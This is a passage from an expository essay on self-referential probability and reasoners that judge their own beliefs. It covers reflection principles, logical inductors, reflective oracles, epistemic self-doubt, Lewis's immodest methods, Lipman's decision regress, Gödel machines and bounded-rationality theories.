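Every possible value leads to a different one, so no value is consistent. The case resembles the liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false." The proof of Tarski's theorem about arithmetical truth uses a similar sentence.

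Even a reasoner that knows only its own certainties will contradict itself. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) starts with a minimal set of probability laws and adds the principle that if a sentence has probability 1, then the claim that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. A contradiction follows in three steps.

1. Let λ be the sentence "λ does not have probability 1".
2. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the principle, the reasoner is certain that λ has probability 1, so it is certain that λ is false. It can't be certain of both λ and its negation, so λ doesn't have probability 1.
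3. The reasoner has now proved λ, and it gives probability 1 to whatever it proves. This contradicts step 2.

The last step works only if the principle is one of the reasoner's own axioms. The proof leaves open whether the principle could be true of a reasoner that does not have it as an axiom.

One response is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, as the philosopher Saul Kripke did for the liar. *How to express self-referential probability* takes this approach and uses the word "true" to state the principle that a reasoner knows its own probabilities. The price is that many sentences may end up without a truth value. In an excerpt published in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász object that nothing limits how many, and that a great deal of ordinary self-reference would be lost along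 with the paradoxes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI safety.)

### Knowing one's probabilities to within any margin

Christiano and his co-authors instead gave every sentence a probability and made the reasoner's knowledge of its probabilities slightly inexact. Their reflection principle applies to every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

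A reasoner that gives φ a probability of 0.42 is therefore certain that this probability lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.42. The principle doesn't require the converse, that the reasoner be certain of such a statement only when it is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that requiring both would bring the contradiction back.

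*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, gives the example of a sentence G that amounts to "P(G) < 0.3". If P(G) were 0.29, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was below 0.3, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.31, the reasoner would be certain that P(G) was not below 0.3, so P(G) would have to be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. The reasoner is then certain that P(G) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it doesn't know whether P(G) is slightly below 0.3. It gives this a probability of 0.3, the same as it gives G.

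These beliefs are coherent because assigning coherent probabilities is equivalent to assigning weights to models of the axioms. In some of these models, the symbol P(G) stands for a number that is below 0.3 by an amount smaller than any ordinary positive fraction.

The reasoner can still be certain of something false. If G is the sentence "P(G) < 1", the same argument shows that P(G) must be 1, so the reasoner is certain that P(G) is below 1 when it isn't. The error is smaller than any positive fraction but isn't zero.

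The proof that such probabilities exist works as follows.

1. Collect all the coherent probability assignments that give the axioms probability 1, in a language with an added symbol P. Nothing yet connects this symbol with any particular assignment.
2. Take an assignment Q from the collection and describe it with the new symbol, by listing "a < P(φ) < b" whenever Q(φ) lies between a and b.
3. Match Q with every assignment in the collection that is certain of this whole description.
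4. Find an assignment that is matched with itself. It is certain of its own description, as the reflection principle requires.

Step 4 uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that assign a set of points to each point. The sentence "P(G) < 0.3" shows why the inexactness matters.

| Probability that Q gives G | Probability of G in the assignments matched with Q |
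|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 |
| Exactly 0.3 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 0.3 | 0 |

An assignment can match itself only if the same number can appear in both columns, which happens at 0.3. If the description included exact values, the middle row would also have to be 0, since 0.3 is not below 0.3, and no assignment would match itself.

The theorem gives no way to compute the probabilities, and no program could, because they are coherent for all of arithmetic. The reasoner also can't be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. Suppose it were certain of this and of its own coherence. It could then reason about G, the sentence "P(G) < 1", as an outsider would. It would reason that if P(G) were below 1, it would be certain of that, and therefore certain of G, so P(G) would be 1. It would conclude that P(G) is 1 and therefore that G is false, so it would have to give G a probability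 of 0. But the principle has already forced that probability to be 1.

*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* strengthens this result by proving that a coherent reasoner that obeys the principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys the principle. This rules out the hope that led to the post, that a reasoner could start with a small probability for this claim and become better at reasoning about itself by repeated conditioning. A reasoner might still be able to believe some weaker principle about itself.

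The reflection principle also doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. A reader of Yudkowsky's announcement imagined an agent that can take 5 points for certain or choose an option that pays 10 points unless G is true, where G is "P(G) < 0.1". G has a probability of 0.1, so the second option is worth 9 points on average. Yet an agent can satisfy the principle and always take the 5. Such an agent assigns an infinitesimal probability to choosing the second option. Conditional on choosing it, the agent can consider G more likely than not, which makes the option look worth less than 5 points. The principle doesn't constrain beliefs that are conditional on an event with infinitesimal probability.

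### Learning one's own prices

A logical inductor's prices are the outputs of a program, so sentences of arithmetic can describe them. Garrabrant and colleagues prove an introspection theorem that applies to any sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a fast program can list, with an interval for each day. For each n, consider the sentence stating that the price of φ_n on day n is inside that day's interval. As n grows, the price of this sentence approaches 1 when it is true and 0 when it is false. The theorem does not cover cases where the price of φ_n is within a small margin of either end of the interval, but this margin can shrink toward zero over time.

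The paradoxical sentence also becomes a sequence of sentences, one for each day. G_n is the sentence "on day n, the price of G_n is below 30 cents". The price on day n settles whether G_n is true, and the deductive process will eventually list either G_n or its negation.

- If the price were 25 cents day after day, every G_n would be true. A trader could buy each day and gain 75 cents per share.
- If the price were 35 cents, every G_n would be false. A trader could sell and gain 35 cents per share.

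The price must approach 30 cents to stop both traders. At 29.99 cents, however, G_n is still true, so a share seems to offer a profit of about 70 cents. Traders can't exploit this because their orders must change continuously with the price. A trader that buys at 29 cents and sells at 31 must stop trading somewhere in between, and the market can set its price near that point. A trader whose orders change more steeply only pushes the price closer to 30. A trader that buys one share every day, regardless of the exact price, has no reliable profit either, because the fraction of true sentences keeps returning to about 30%.

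Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with asking a person how likely this claim is to be true: "At exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." Confidence in either answer would make that answer wrong, so the person should keep their probability so close to 80% that they can't tell whether it is above or below.

A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, unlike the probabilities from 2013, and the inductor's errors about its own prices are ordinary positive numbers that shrink with time. But nothing guarantees how soon these errors become small, and the inductor may be badly wrong about its own prices on any given day.

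### An oracle that answers at random

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program couldn't answer unaided. *Reflective Oracles* (2015), by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, introduced a kind that can answer questions about programs that consult it. Each query is whether a program M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. If M always halts with an output of 0 or 1, the oracle must answer "yes" when the probability is greater than p and "no" when it is smaller. When the two are equal, it may answer at random.

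The paradox becomes a program that queries whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no.

| How the oracle answers | Chance that the program outputs 1 | Does the oracle obey its rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0 | No, because 0 is less than 0.3 |
| Always "no" | 1 | No, because 1 is more than 0.3 |
| "No" 30% of the time | 0.3 | Yes, because either answer is acceptable at exactly 0.3 |

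The program can't make the oracle wrong, because the oracle gives a fresh random answer to each question. No computer can implement a reflective oracle, although some are computable in the limit. Reflective oracles were first used in game theory, where each player has to predict others who are also predicting that player.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies reflective oracles to a reasoner that predicts a sequence of bits. Ordinary Solomonoff induction treats all possible programs as hypotheses and averages their forecasts, giving shorter programs more weight. The averaged forecasts are computable only in the limit, so the hypotheses can't in general use them. Giving every hypothesis an ordinary oracle doesn't help, because the averaged forecasts then become too hard to compute even with that oracle. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is one of the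 hypotheses it averages, and others can refer to its forecasts.

This matters for patterns that cover only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. Kusum cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary predictor can fail to learn even this. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits, so that infinitely often it gave the correct even bit a probability well short of 1. (A rescaled version of the predictor does learn such patterns.)

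Kusum proves that the reflective predictor learns every computable pattern of this kind, no matter how the other bits are generated. The proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the pattern where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. Every hypothesis in the average has a positive weight, so none can outperform the predictor by more than a fixed total amount. The constructed hypothesis can outperform it only where the pattern applies, so the predictor's forecasts there must approach the correct ones.

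This hypothesis copies the current forecast wherever it makes no prediction of its own, so it is a Bayesian counterpart to the trader that sometimes does not bet.

A pattern may also set only a lower and an upper limit on the probability of the next bit. If the sequence comes from a process within those limits, the predictor's forecasts approach that range with probability 1. Kusum shows that the expected total of their squared distances from the range is at most about 0.35 × (K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the limits and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the predictor should miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average in an infinite sequence.

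Kusum's predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If it makes infinitely many forecasts near 0.7, the fraction of those bits that are 1 will end up near 0.7. Logical inductors have a weaker guarantee unless they receive each answer before assigning a probability to the next sentence. Kusum's predictor always receives each answer first, so its task is easier. Its guarantees also don't extend to sentences that nobody will ever settle.

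Kusum constructs a second predictor whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in the class, including forecasts for histories that may never occur. It is an open question whether the original predictor's forecasts are also enough.

### Using a way of reasoning and endorsing it

A reasoner that can describe its own probabilities can also ask whether they are the right ones. In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski distinguishes between using a way of reasoning and endorsing it. Mathematicians who use set theory believe it is consistent, but set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so their reasons for trusting it come from outside the system. Similarly, a reasoner can update by conditioning and still think that some other method would serve it better.

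A Bayesian might reply that nobody can prefer other probabilities to their own, because someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.25 expects 0.25 to get a better Brier score than any other number. Demski agrees when the other probabilities are written out in full, but thinks a reasoner can prefer probabilities it knows only by description.

Suppose a reasoner knows that N is the product of two different large primes and wonders whether the smaller one ends in 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so it assigns this a probability of 0.25. It also has a program that it trusts to factor N correctly.

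| Source of the probability | Probability | Expected Brier score, by the reasoner's present beliefs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoner's own rule | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| A rival who says 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.610 |
| "Factor N, then say 1 or 0" | Unknown until the program runs | 0 |

The reasoner should prefer the last rule to its own, although it can't yet tell what probability that rule will give. If the program takes little enough computation, the reasoner should run it and adopt the result. This change of mind needs no new observation, and Demski treats such cases as grounds for justified updates that aren't Bayesian.

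To rule out justified updates that aren't conditioning, a Bayesian would have to believe that only observation, never thinking, provides information. Demski finds no justification for this belief except in a reasoner with unlimited computing power. A person can also believe that their probabilities are off without knowing in which direction, which undermines the milder defense that their probabilities must be well calibrated because they would otherwise have corrected them. If they do know the direction, the correction may itself be a justified update that isn't conditioning.

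### Longer thought and whatever one comes to believe

The factoring program deserves trust because the reasoner knows how it works. Its own later beliefs are a harder case. In 1984, Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* states as follows:

P_now(q given P_later(q) = x) = x

Reflection requires that if I suppose I will later give q a probability of 0.9, I give it 0.9 on that supposition. This is stronger than requiring my present probability to equal the average I expect later. Suppose I now give q a probability of 0.5 and expect to give it either 0.9 or 0.1 tomorrow, with equal chances. The average is 0.5, as it should be, even if I think tomorrow's number will be pure noise. But if I do think that, reflection fails, because on the supposition that I will give q 0.9 tomorrow, I still give q 0.5.

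Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors approximately trust their own later probabilities, a property they call self-trust. For example, on day n, a logical inductor's probability for φ_n, conditional on its probability for φ_n being above 0.7 on some later day, is at least about 0.7. The approximation improves as n grows.

An exact version would fail for paradoxical sentences. Let q be "my later probability for q will be below 0.3". If I suppose that this later probability will be 0.2, then q is true, so I should give it 1 rather than 0.2. The theorem avoids this by replacing the sharp cutoff with a weight that increases gradually as later probabilities rise past the threshold.

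A reasoner can trust itself without trusting everything it will later believe. The standard example is Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would change his judgement and had himself tied to the mast. Demski holds that a reasoner should trust a good process of thought and its next result, but not a belief that comes from an interruption of that process. In a forum discussion, he conceded that this restriction doesn't follow from the formal requirements on belief and is only the interpretation of them that he considers sensible.

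A logical inductor's later prices are the numbers that its program defines. A computer running the program could display different numbers if a cosmic ray changed a bit in its memory, so a reasoner can trust the calculation completely and still discount what the machine displays. Suppose a correct calculation of a statement's probability is equally likely to end at 0.9 or 0.1, and the reasoner would trust either result. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault will replace the result with one of those two numbers at random. If it supposes that the screen will show 0.9, it should give the statement a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.82.

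In the same discussion, one participant suggested that one logical inductor should trust another, because any process that satisfies the logical induction criterion counts as good reasoning. Another participant disagreed, even when the other inductor has had vastly longer to think. This participant said that two inductors do have reason to trust each other eventually on questions where they get enough feedback, but that claim rests on an unpublished theorem that outsiders can't check.

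The objection is most convincing for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. One inductor's price might settle at 0.6 and another's at 0.9. No proof will ever show that either is wrong, and no trader will exploit either. A reasoner has no reason to defer to its later probabilities for these sentences, because by the criterion's standard there is no answer for longer thought to approach.

### Doubting one's present judgement

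A person may have reason to doubt the beliefs she holds now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a doctor who has just diagnosed an embolism when a colleague points out that she hasn't slept for 36 hours. She should probably become less confident. But if she is coherent and knows exactly what she believes, she can't regard her present confidence as too high. If she gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.95 and is certain that she does, conditioning on that fact tells her nothing new, so her probability stays at 0.95.

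Philosophers have studied an extreme case, the anti-expert, who believes a statement if it is false and doesn't believe it if it is true. No consistent person with perfect knowledge of their own beliefs can think they are an anti-expert about a statement. Yet everyone would be an anti-expert about the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 1/2", if believing a sentence means giving it a probability of at least 1/2. Perfect self-knowledge thus makes both the paradox and the doctor's self-doubt incoherent.

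Andy Egan and Adam Elga advise someone with evidence of their own anti-expertise to change the belief and conclude that they have been an anti-expert, rather than that they are one. The encyclopedia's objection is that if only their past self was at fault, their present self has no reason to change anything.

Logical induction suggests an answer to this objection. If past prices near 0.9 have come true only 70% of the time, a trader can profit by selling at 0.9, which pushes today's price down. The record of past errors changes the present price without a separate judgement that the price is wrong. Demski describes a simpler correction. An observer of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … who keeps giving "1" a probability of 1/3 may never think of the alternating pattern, but can still see that half the bits are 1s and raise the probability to 1/2. He adds that good calibration is computationally hard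 in general, so this example may be misleadingly easy.

People can also doubt themselves coherently by comparing their probabilities with another standard. One proposal is to adopt the probability an ideally rational person would have with the same evidence. Elga points out that the ideal person may not be certain of being ideal, so even their probabilities may need correcting. The proposal doesn't help with a distant digit of pi if the ideal person is logically omniscient, because that person already knows the digit.

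Sherrilyn Roush uses a measurable standard, which is how often the statements a person holds with a given confidence turn out true. The doctor might be 95% sure of her diagnosis and also think that, when she is this tired, such diagnoses are probably right only 70% of the time. Coherence allows this as long as she isn't completely certain of both her confidence and her reliability. She then has a reason to lower her confidence toward 70%.

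Knowing how reliable your reasoning is doesn't correct the mistakes in it. In an example from Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and Anton is right about what it supports. Both then learn that people in their condition reason correctly only 60% of the time. If each becomes 60% confident in their own conclusion, Ana is 60% confident in the wrong one. Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose that both should be 60% confident in the conclusion that the evidence supports. Ana can't follow this advice, because she doesn't know which conclusion that is.

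## Where does the revision of rules by further rules stop, and what does it cost?

A reasoner that changes its rules needs another rule for deciding when to change them. Someone choosing between equal treatment and Benford's law might test both on 100 terms and keep the one with the lower Brier score. They would then have to justify using 100 terms rather than 1,000, and the Brier score rather than another measure. They could compare several such plans by their results on earlier sequences, but that comparison also needs a rule, and so on without end.

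In practice everybody stops somewhere. They might stop at a rule that passes its own test, show that the series of questions ends, or hold one standard fixed and let everything below it change. Each of these ends the regress without showing that the reasoner's current probabilities are any good.

### A method that rates itself best

David Lewis's *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971) discusses inductive methods, which are systematic ways of turning evidence into probabilities. An inductive method can be used to estimate how accurate various methods are, including itself. Lewis calls a method immodest if, by the estimates it produces, no rival is more accurate.

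Lewis argues that nobody should adopt a method that doesn't recommend itself. Trusting a method means following its recommendations, so if it rates a rival as more accurate, you should switch to the rival. If the rival recommends yet another method, you should switch again, and you can stop only at a method that recommends itself. He compares a method that recommends a rival to a consumer magazine that recommends a competing magazine.

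But a method can be immodest and still worthless. Lewis borrows the example of a fortune-teller who looks into her crystal ball to find out whether it is reliable, and sees "Yes".

More respectable methods can have the same problem. Lewis applied his test to a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied. Each method adds λ imaginary observations to the real ones and spreads them evenly over the k possible kinds. If s_i of the s things observed so far are of kind i, the probability that the next one is of kind i is (s_i + λ/k)/(s + λ). For first digits there are nine kinds, so k = 9.

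| λ | Probability of a 1 after one term, which began with a 1 | Probability of a 1 after ten terms, three of which began with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 |
| 9 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 90 | 0.121 | 0.130 |
| Infinite | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With λ = 0 the method uses only the counts. With λ = 9 it is Laplace's rule extended to nine kinds, and with λ infinite it is equal treatment, which is unaffected by the data. After the ten terms, one can use each method to estimate how well the others will predict the next term.

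| Method that makes the estimate | Expected Brier score of λ = 0 | Expected Brier score of λ = 9 | Expected Brier score of λ infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.210 | 0.218 | 0.246 |
| λ = 9 | 0.174 | 0.166 | 0.176 |
| λ infinite | 0.134 | 0.109 | 0.099 |

In each row, the method that made the estimate has the best (lowest) score, as always happens with the Brier score. All three methods are immodest by this measure, so immodesty can't help anyone choose between them.

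Lewis used a different measure, based on errors in estimating how common each kind is, and calculated that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given evidence. This would settle the choice of method, but sometimes in favor of a bad one. When all the observed things are of one kind, or nothing has been observed yet, the immodest method is λ = 0. After a single term that began with a 1, this method would assign probability 1 to the next term beginning with a 1 too. Lewis's result also depends on including errors in circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. Without those errors, every method in the family is immodest on any evidence.

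Lewis kept the requirement and proposed changing the measure of accuracy, looking beyond Carnap's family of methods, or both. He was probably right that the measure was the problem, but changing it restarts the regress, because we then need a rule for choosing measures of accuracy.

Immodesty also depends on which rivals one considers. The reasoner who gave a probability of 0.25 to "the smaller prime factor of N ends in 3" was immodest when the only rivals were other fixed probabilities, but not once they included factoring N and then assigning 1 or 0.

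### Deciding how to decide

Savage's bettor faces a regress of effort as well as a regress of rules, because choosing well takes thought and so does choosing how much to think. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, starts from Savage's question and asks whether a model can ever include all of these choices.

In one of Lipman's examples, a person chooses between $100 for certain and a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. If the number was chosen at random, it has about a 1 in 1,150 chance of being prime, so the bet is worth about $199.83. A perfect test would let the person take the $100 when the number is prime, which adds about 9 cents on average, so they should run the test only if it costs less than that. But they may not know what the test would cost on their computer. They could read the manual or look for a faster program,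 but they may not know what those would cost either.

Lipman builds the person's options in levels. The lowest level contains the actions. The next adds every procedure for reducing uncertainty about the actions, which creates new uncertainty about the procedures. The level after that adds every procedure for reducing this new uncertainty, and so on. The regress stops if some level already contains every way of reducing the uncertainty about its own options. Such a level is a fixed point, because adding another level changes nothing.

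Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on are not enough in general. A procedure might do one calculation about the uncertainty at level 1, then one about level 2, and so on without end. Each numbered level contains only procedures that deal with the levels below it, so this procedure isn't in any of them. It needs a further level after all the numbered ones, and there must be more levels after that. Lipman proves that continuing the levels far enough through the infinite numbers of set theory eventually adds nothing new.

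The proof needs some limit on how much a single calculation can reveal. Without one, every set of possible states would have a calculation that tests whether the true state is in it. Any set has more subsets than members, so the calculations would always outnumber the states meant to describe the person's uncertainty about them. The numbered levels are enough if the limits are stricter, so that each calculation has finitely many possible results and concerns a limited, finite number of levels, and there is a maximum number of steps. A bettor with an ordinary computer and a deadline would meet these conditions.

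At the fixed point, the person picks whichever option looks best to them. Nobody can object that the person should first have considered whether their decision procedure was a bad choice, because considering that was one of the options. Lipman's construction is for the economist modelling the person, who doesn't have to work through the levels themselves.

This answers Savage's worry that allowing for the cost of thinking might lead to paradox. But it takes as given how the person sees the options, and Lipman says this view may be seriously flawed. In the example, the person can cut the regress short because no amount of thinking at any level can be worth more than a free and perfect test, which would be worth 9 cents. Someone who gave the number a 50% chance of being prime would value the same test at $50 and might pay for a lot of useless calculation. Both people choose optimally at their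 own fixed points, but they differ in the probability they started with. Lipman leaves the origin of such probabilities as an "important and difficult problem".

The proof also doesn't show how to construct the fixed point, and even there, no procedure resolves the uncertainty about itself.

### One standard that never changes

Logical induction puts all the rules on one level. One trader might follow Benford's law. Another might track how well Benford's law and equal treatment have done so far and follow the better one, and a third might compare several ways of keeping score. If they all run in polynomial time, they are on the same list and bet against the same prices. A trader that revises rules has no special authority, and it loses money if it revises them badly.

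Nothing that happens in the market can change the program that combines the traders, the time limit on traders, or the definition of exploitation. People have to choose all of these before the market opens, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that people could also choose to restrict the traders to simpler formulas. A logical inductor's self-trust follows from the logical induction criterion, so it doesn't independently support these choices.

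A fixed criterion is still a better test than immodesty, because a reasoner can fail it whatever it thinks of itself. If the fortune-teller's prices were wrong in a pattern that a fast program could detect, a trader who ignored the crystal ball could win unlimited money from her.

The drawback is that the method doesn't address Lipman's problem of choosing what to think about. Someone who cares only about Goldbach's conjecture can't direct a logical inductor's computation to related sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that another program could direct the computation, using a partly trained logical inductor to identify related facts, but they call this speculative.

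### A machine that must prove each change worthwhile

In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber describes his design for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that decides on rewrites.

1. The initial software contains some ordinary problem solver, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the software itself and a utility function, which defines what the machine is supposed to achieve.
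2. The searcher tries out proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs.
3. When it finds a proof that a particular rewrite is useful by the standard of the utility function, the machine carries out the rewrite.

Any change must pass the test that is in force when the machine makes it. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains that, to pass, the machine must have proved that continuing to search for a better rewrite isn't useful. Schmidhuber therefore calls every rewrite globally optimal. This is a much stricter form of immodesty because it requires a proof instead of an estimate, but the proof still depends on the machine's own axioms. If those axioms describe the world wrongly, a rewrite can be provably optimal and still harmful.

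Incompleteness limits which changes a Gödel machine can make, because the usefulness of a rewrite may depend on a true statement that the machine's axioms can't prove. For example, the slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that it always will. Suppose a Gödel machine whose only axioms for arithmetic are Peano's could save time by removing a check for other outputs, and that removing it is worthwhile only if no other output ever occurs. The machine will keep the check forever because it can't prove this. A logical inductor, which doesn't need a proof, would learn to expect no other output from each new run.

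Before rewriting its searcher, a machine might try to prove that everything the new searcher proves from the same axioms will be true. Such a proof would imply that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency. The machine has to justify the new searcher in some narrower way or do without it.

Schmidhuber accepts that only provably useful improvements are available. The 2007 paper adds that if no rewrite is provably useful, "then humans will not find one either". That is true of people who insist on a proof from the same axioms, but an engineer who had watched the slow program run correctly a million times might well remove the check, and would be right to do so.

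The search for proofs is also very slow. Schmidhuber bases it on universal search, which runs all possible programs side by side and gives a program of L bits about 1/2^L of the total time. The table shows how long the search takes to complete a proof that the right program could write in one second.

| Length of the program that writes the proof | Time the search takes |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 12 days |
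| 30 bits | about 34 years |
| 50 bits | about 36 million years |

Fifty bits is about six characters of text. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because this delay is a fixed multiple, however difficult the problem, and the usual notation for running times ignores fixed multiples. He adds that the machine can reduce the delay by rewriting its searcher. But the original searcher has to find the proof that justifies the first such rewrite at its original speed.

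### How long a logical inductor takes

Logical induction limits the traders' running time and how much they can lose, but it doesn't limit the reasoner's own running time. Garrabrant and colleagues say their algorithm has "abysmal runtime" but give no figure. They also say its running time is underspecified, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and tries out the fractions.

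The daily search for prices can take a huge amount of computation. If the combined trader trades in 50 sentences, the program may have to go through all 2⁵⁰ ways the sentences could be true or false, about a million billion, to check a single list of prices. Even if it only tried prices in whole cents, there would be 101⁵⁰ lists to check, which is more than a googol. Whole cents will not always be fine enough, because the gain that the program allows the combined trader halves every day.

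A different algorithm might be faster. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between the time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices and the number of days its prices take to become accurate, but they leave the details to others. They do prove that, for every logical inductor, no program can take a theorem and a margin of error and return a day after which the theorem's price is sure to stay within that margin of 1.

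The proof shows that such a program could be used to sort theorems from all other sentences, which is impossible.

1. Take any sentence S and start two searches. One looks for a proof of S.
2. The other asks the program for a deadline for S at each margin: 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. It then looks for a day after one of these deadlines on which the price of S is still outside the margin.
3. If S is a theorem, the search for a proof will succeed. The other search can't, because the price of a theorem always meets its deadlines.
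4. If S isn't a theorem, there is no proof to find. But a logical inductor never becomes certain of a statement its axioms can't prove, so the price of S approaches a number below 1. It therefore misses some deadline, and the search for a missed deadline succeeds.
5. One of the searches always ends, and whichever it is shows whether S is a theorem.

This rules out a timetable for all theorems at once. It doesn't rule out one for a narrower family of sentences.

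The result raises Savage's problem again. To decide how long to let a logical inductor run before acting on its prices, a person needs to know how far the current prices are from their final values. They could look up the inductor's price for a statement about its own future prices, but that price may not have settled either.

### Replacing the first billion days

Besides setting no timetable, the criterion for logical induction doesn't constrain the probabilities assigned on any finite number of days. For the first billion days, you could change any logical inductor's probability for "1 + 1 = 2" to 0 and for "1 + 1 = 3" to 1. If its original probabilities returned the next day, it would still satisfy the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations.

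To see why it holds, suppose a trader could exploit the altered market. A second trader could then do nothing in the original market for the first billion days, and after that place the same orders as the first trader. Where those orders depend on the altered prices, it would look up those prices in a stored list. The list is very long but finite, so the second trader still counts as efficient. Because later prices are the same in both markets, the two traders' totals would differ only by what the first trader won or lost in the first billion days, which is a limited amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because that market is a logical inductor.

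The same replacement works for any finite number of days, not just a billion, so it can always include today. If you know only that a reasoner satisfies the criterion, you therefore know nothing about the quality of the probability it gives today. The proven results about theorems, frequencies and calibration all concern what happens eventually.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built does better than the criterion requires. It limits each trader's winnings, so a trader near the top of the list couldn't keep winning money from it on "1 + 1 = 3" for a billion days.

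*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two things missing from the theory: an upper limit on what a reasoner with bounded resources can do, and a usable estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need for a given task.

### Putting the limits on the reasoner

Some other theories restrict the reasoner itself. Vadim Kosoy's *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) is about estimators that must answer in polynomial time. An estimator is optimal if no other estimator with the same kind of time limit has a noticeably lower average squared error over a given distribution of questions. For example, if no fast method can predict the last digit of the smaller prime factor of N, then 0.25 is an optimal answer to whether that digit is 3. The program that factors N is no longer included in the comparison because it takes too long.

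This optimality criterion specifies much more directly what makes a probability good for a reasoner with limited time, but it guarantees nothing about any single question. It concerns average performance over a distribution of questions, which someone has to supply, and it only requires that a rival's advantage become negligible as the questions get larger.

Kosoy has also worked on incomplete models, in which a hypothesis can describe only part of the world. For example, if a hypothesis about only the even-numbered bits of a sequence is true, the reasoner's forecasts must come to agree with it. The reasoner no longer assumes that one of its hypotheses describes the truth completely, so it has no guarantee about the parts that no hypothesis covers.

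*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. Each hypothesis pairs a recommended choice with a predicted reward. Roughly, a rational agent has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow the ones whose choices deliver the high rewards predicted.

Suppose that every day an agent can either take 25 cents or make a bet that pays $1 if the next number in a sequence begins with a 1. A hypothesis based on Benford's law recommends the bet and predicts an average payoff of 30 cents. If tests confirm this, the agent should keep betting. Another hypothesis might predict 60 cents from a more complicated strategy that pays only 10. The agent should stop following that hypothesis but test it again now and then, in case it improves. These tests need not cost much in the long run. If the agent runs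 them on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, they take up 100 of the first 10,000 days, and their share keeps shrinking.

This theory covers only hypotheses that a program can compute efficiently, and it doesn't require a probability for every sentence of arithmetic. But it requires tests only "infinitely often", with no deadline for any particular test, so an agent could make foolish choices for a billion days and still meet the requirement. The theory also doesn't single out one way to behave towards other agents. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, which in game theory is a result showing that many different patterns of behaviour can be stable when the same players meet repeatedly.

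A more traditional approach keeps conditioning and requires the reasoner's probabilities to be computable, which is possible for observations such as coin tosses but not for all the sentences of arithmetic. Long-standing Bayesian theorems imply that a coherent reasoner assigns probability 1 to its own beliefs converging to the truth. This is close to immodesty, and sceptics have questioned whether it means much. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) reply by showing that the sequences of observations on which convergence is guaranteed are the algorithmically random ones. Roughly, these are the sequences in which no program can find a pattern to which the reasoner assigns probability 0.

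This replaces "with probability 1" with an exact description of the cases the guarantee covers, but the reasoner has to give up the other sequences, some of which are simple. Huttegger and colleagues, in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency* (2025), prove a related limit on learning an unknown quantity, such as the bias of a coin, from data. Computable Bayesian learning does not reliably find some quantities that a program can compute.

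For another example, suppose a reasoner's probabilities treat the parities of successive digits of pi as tosses of a fair coin. A short program prints the whole sequence, and the reasoner gives that sequence probability 0, so it isn't algorithmically random for this reasoner. The hypothesis that the data are the parities of the digits of pi is true, but its probability starts at 0 and stays there.
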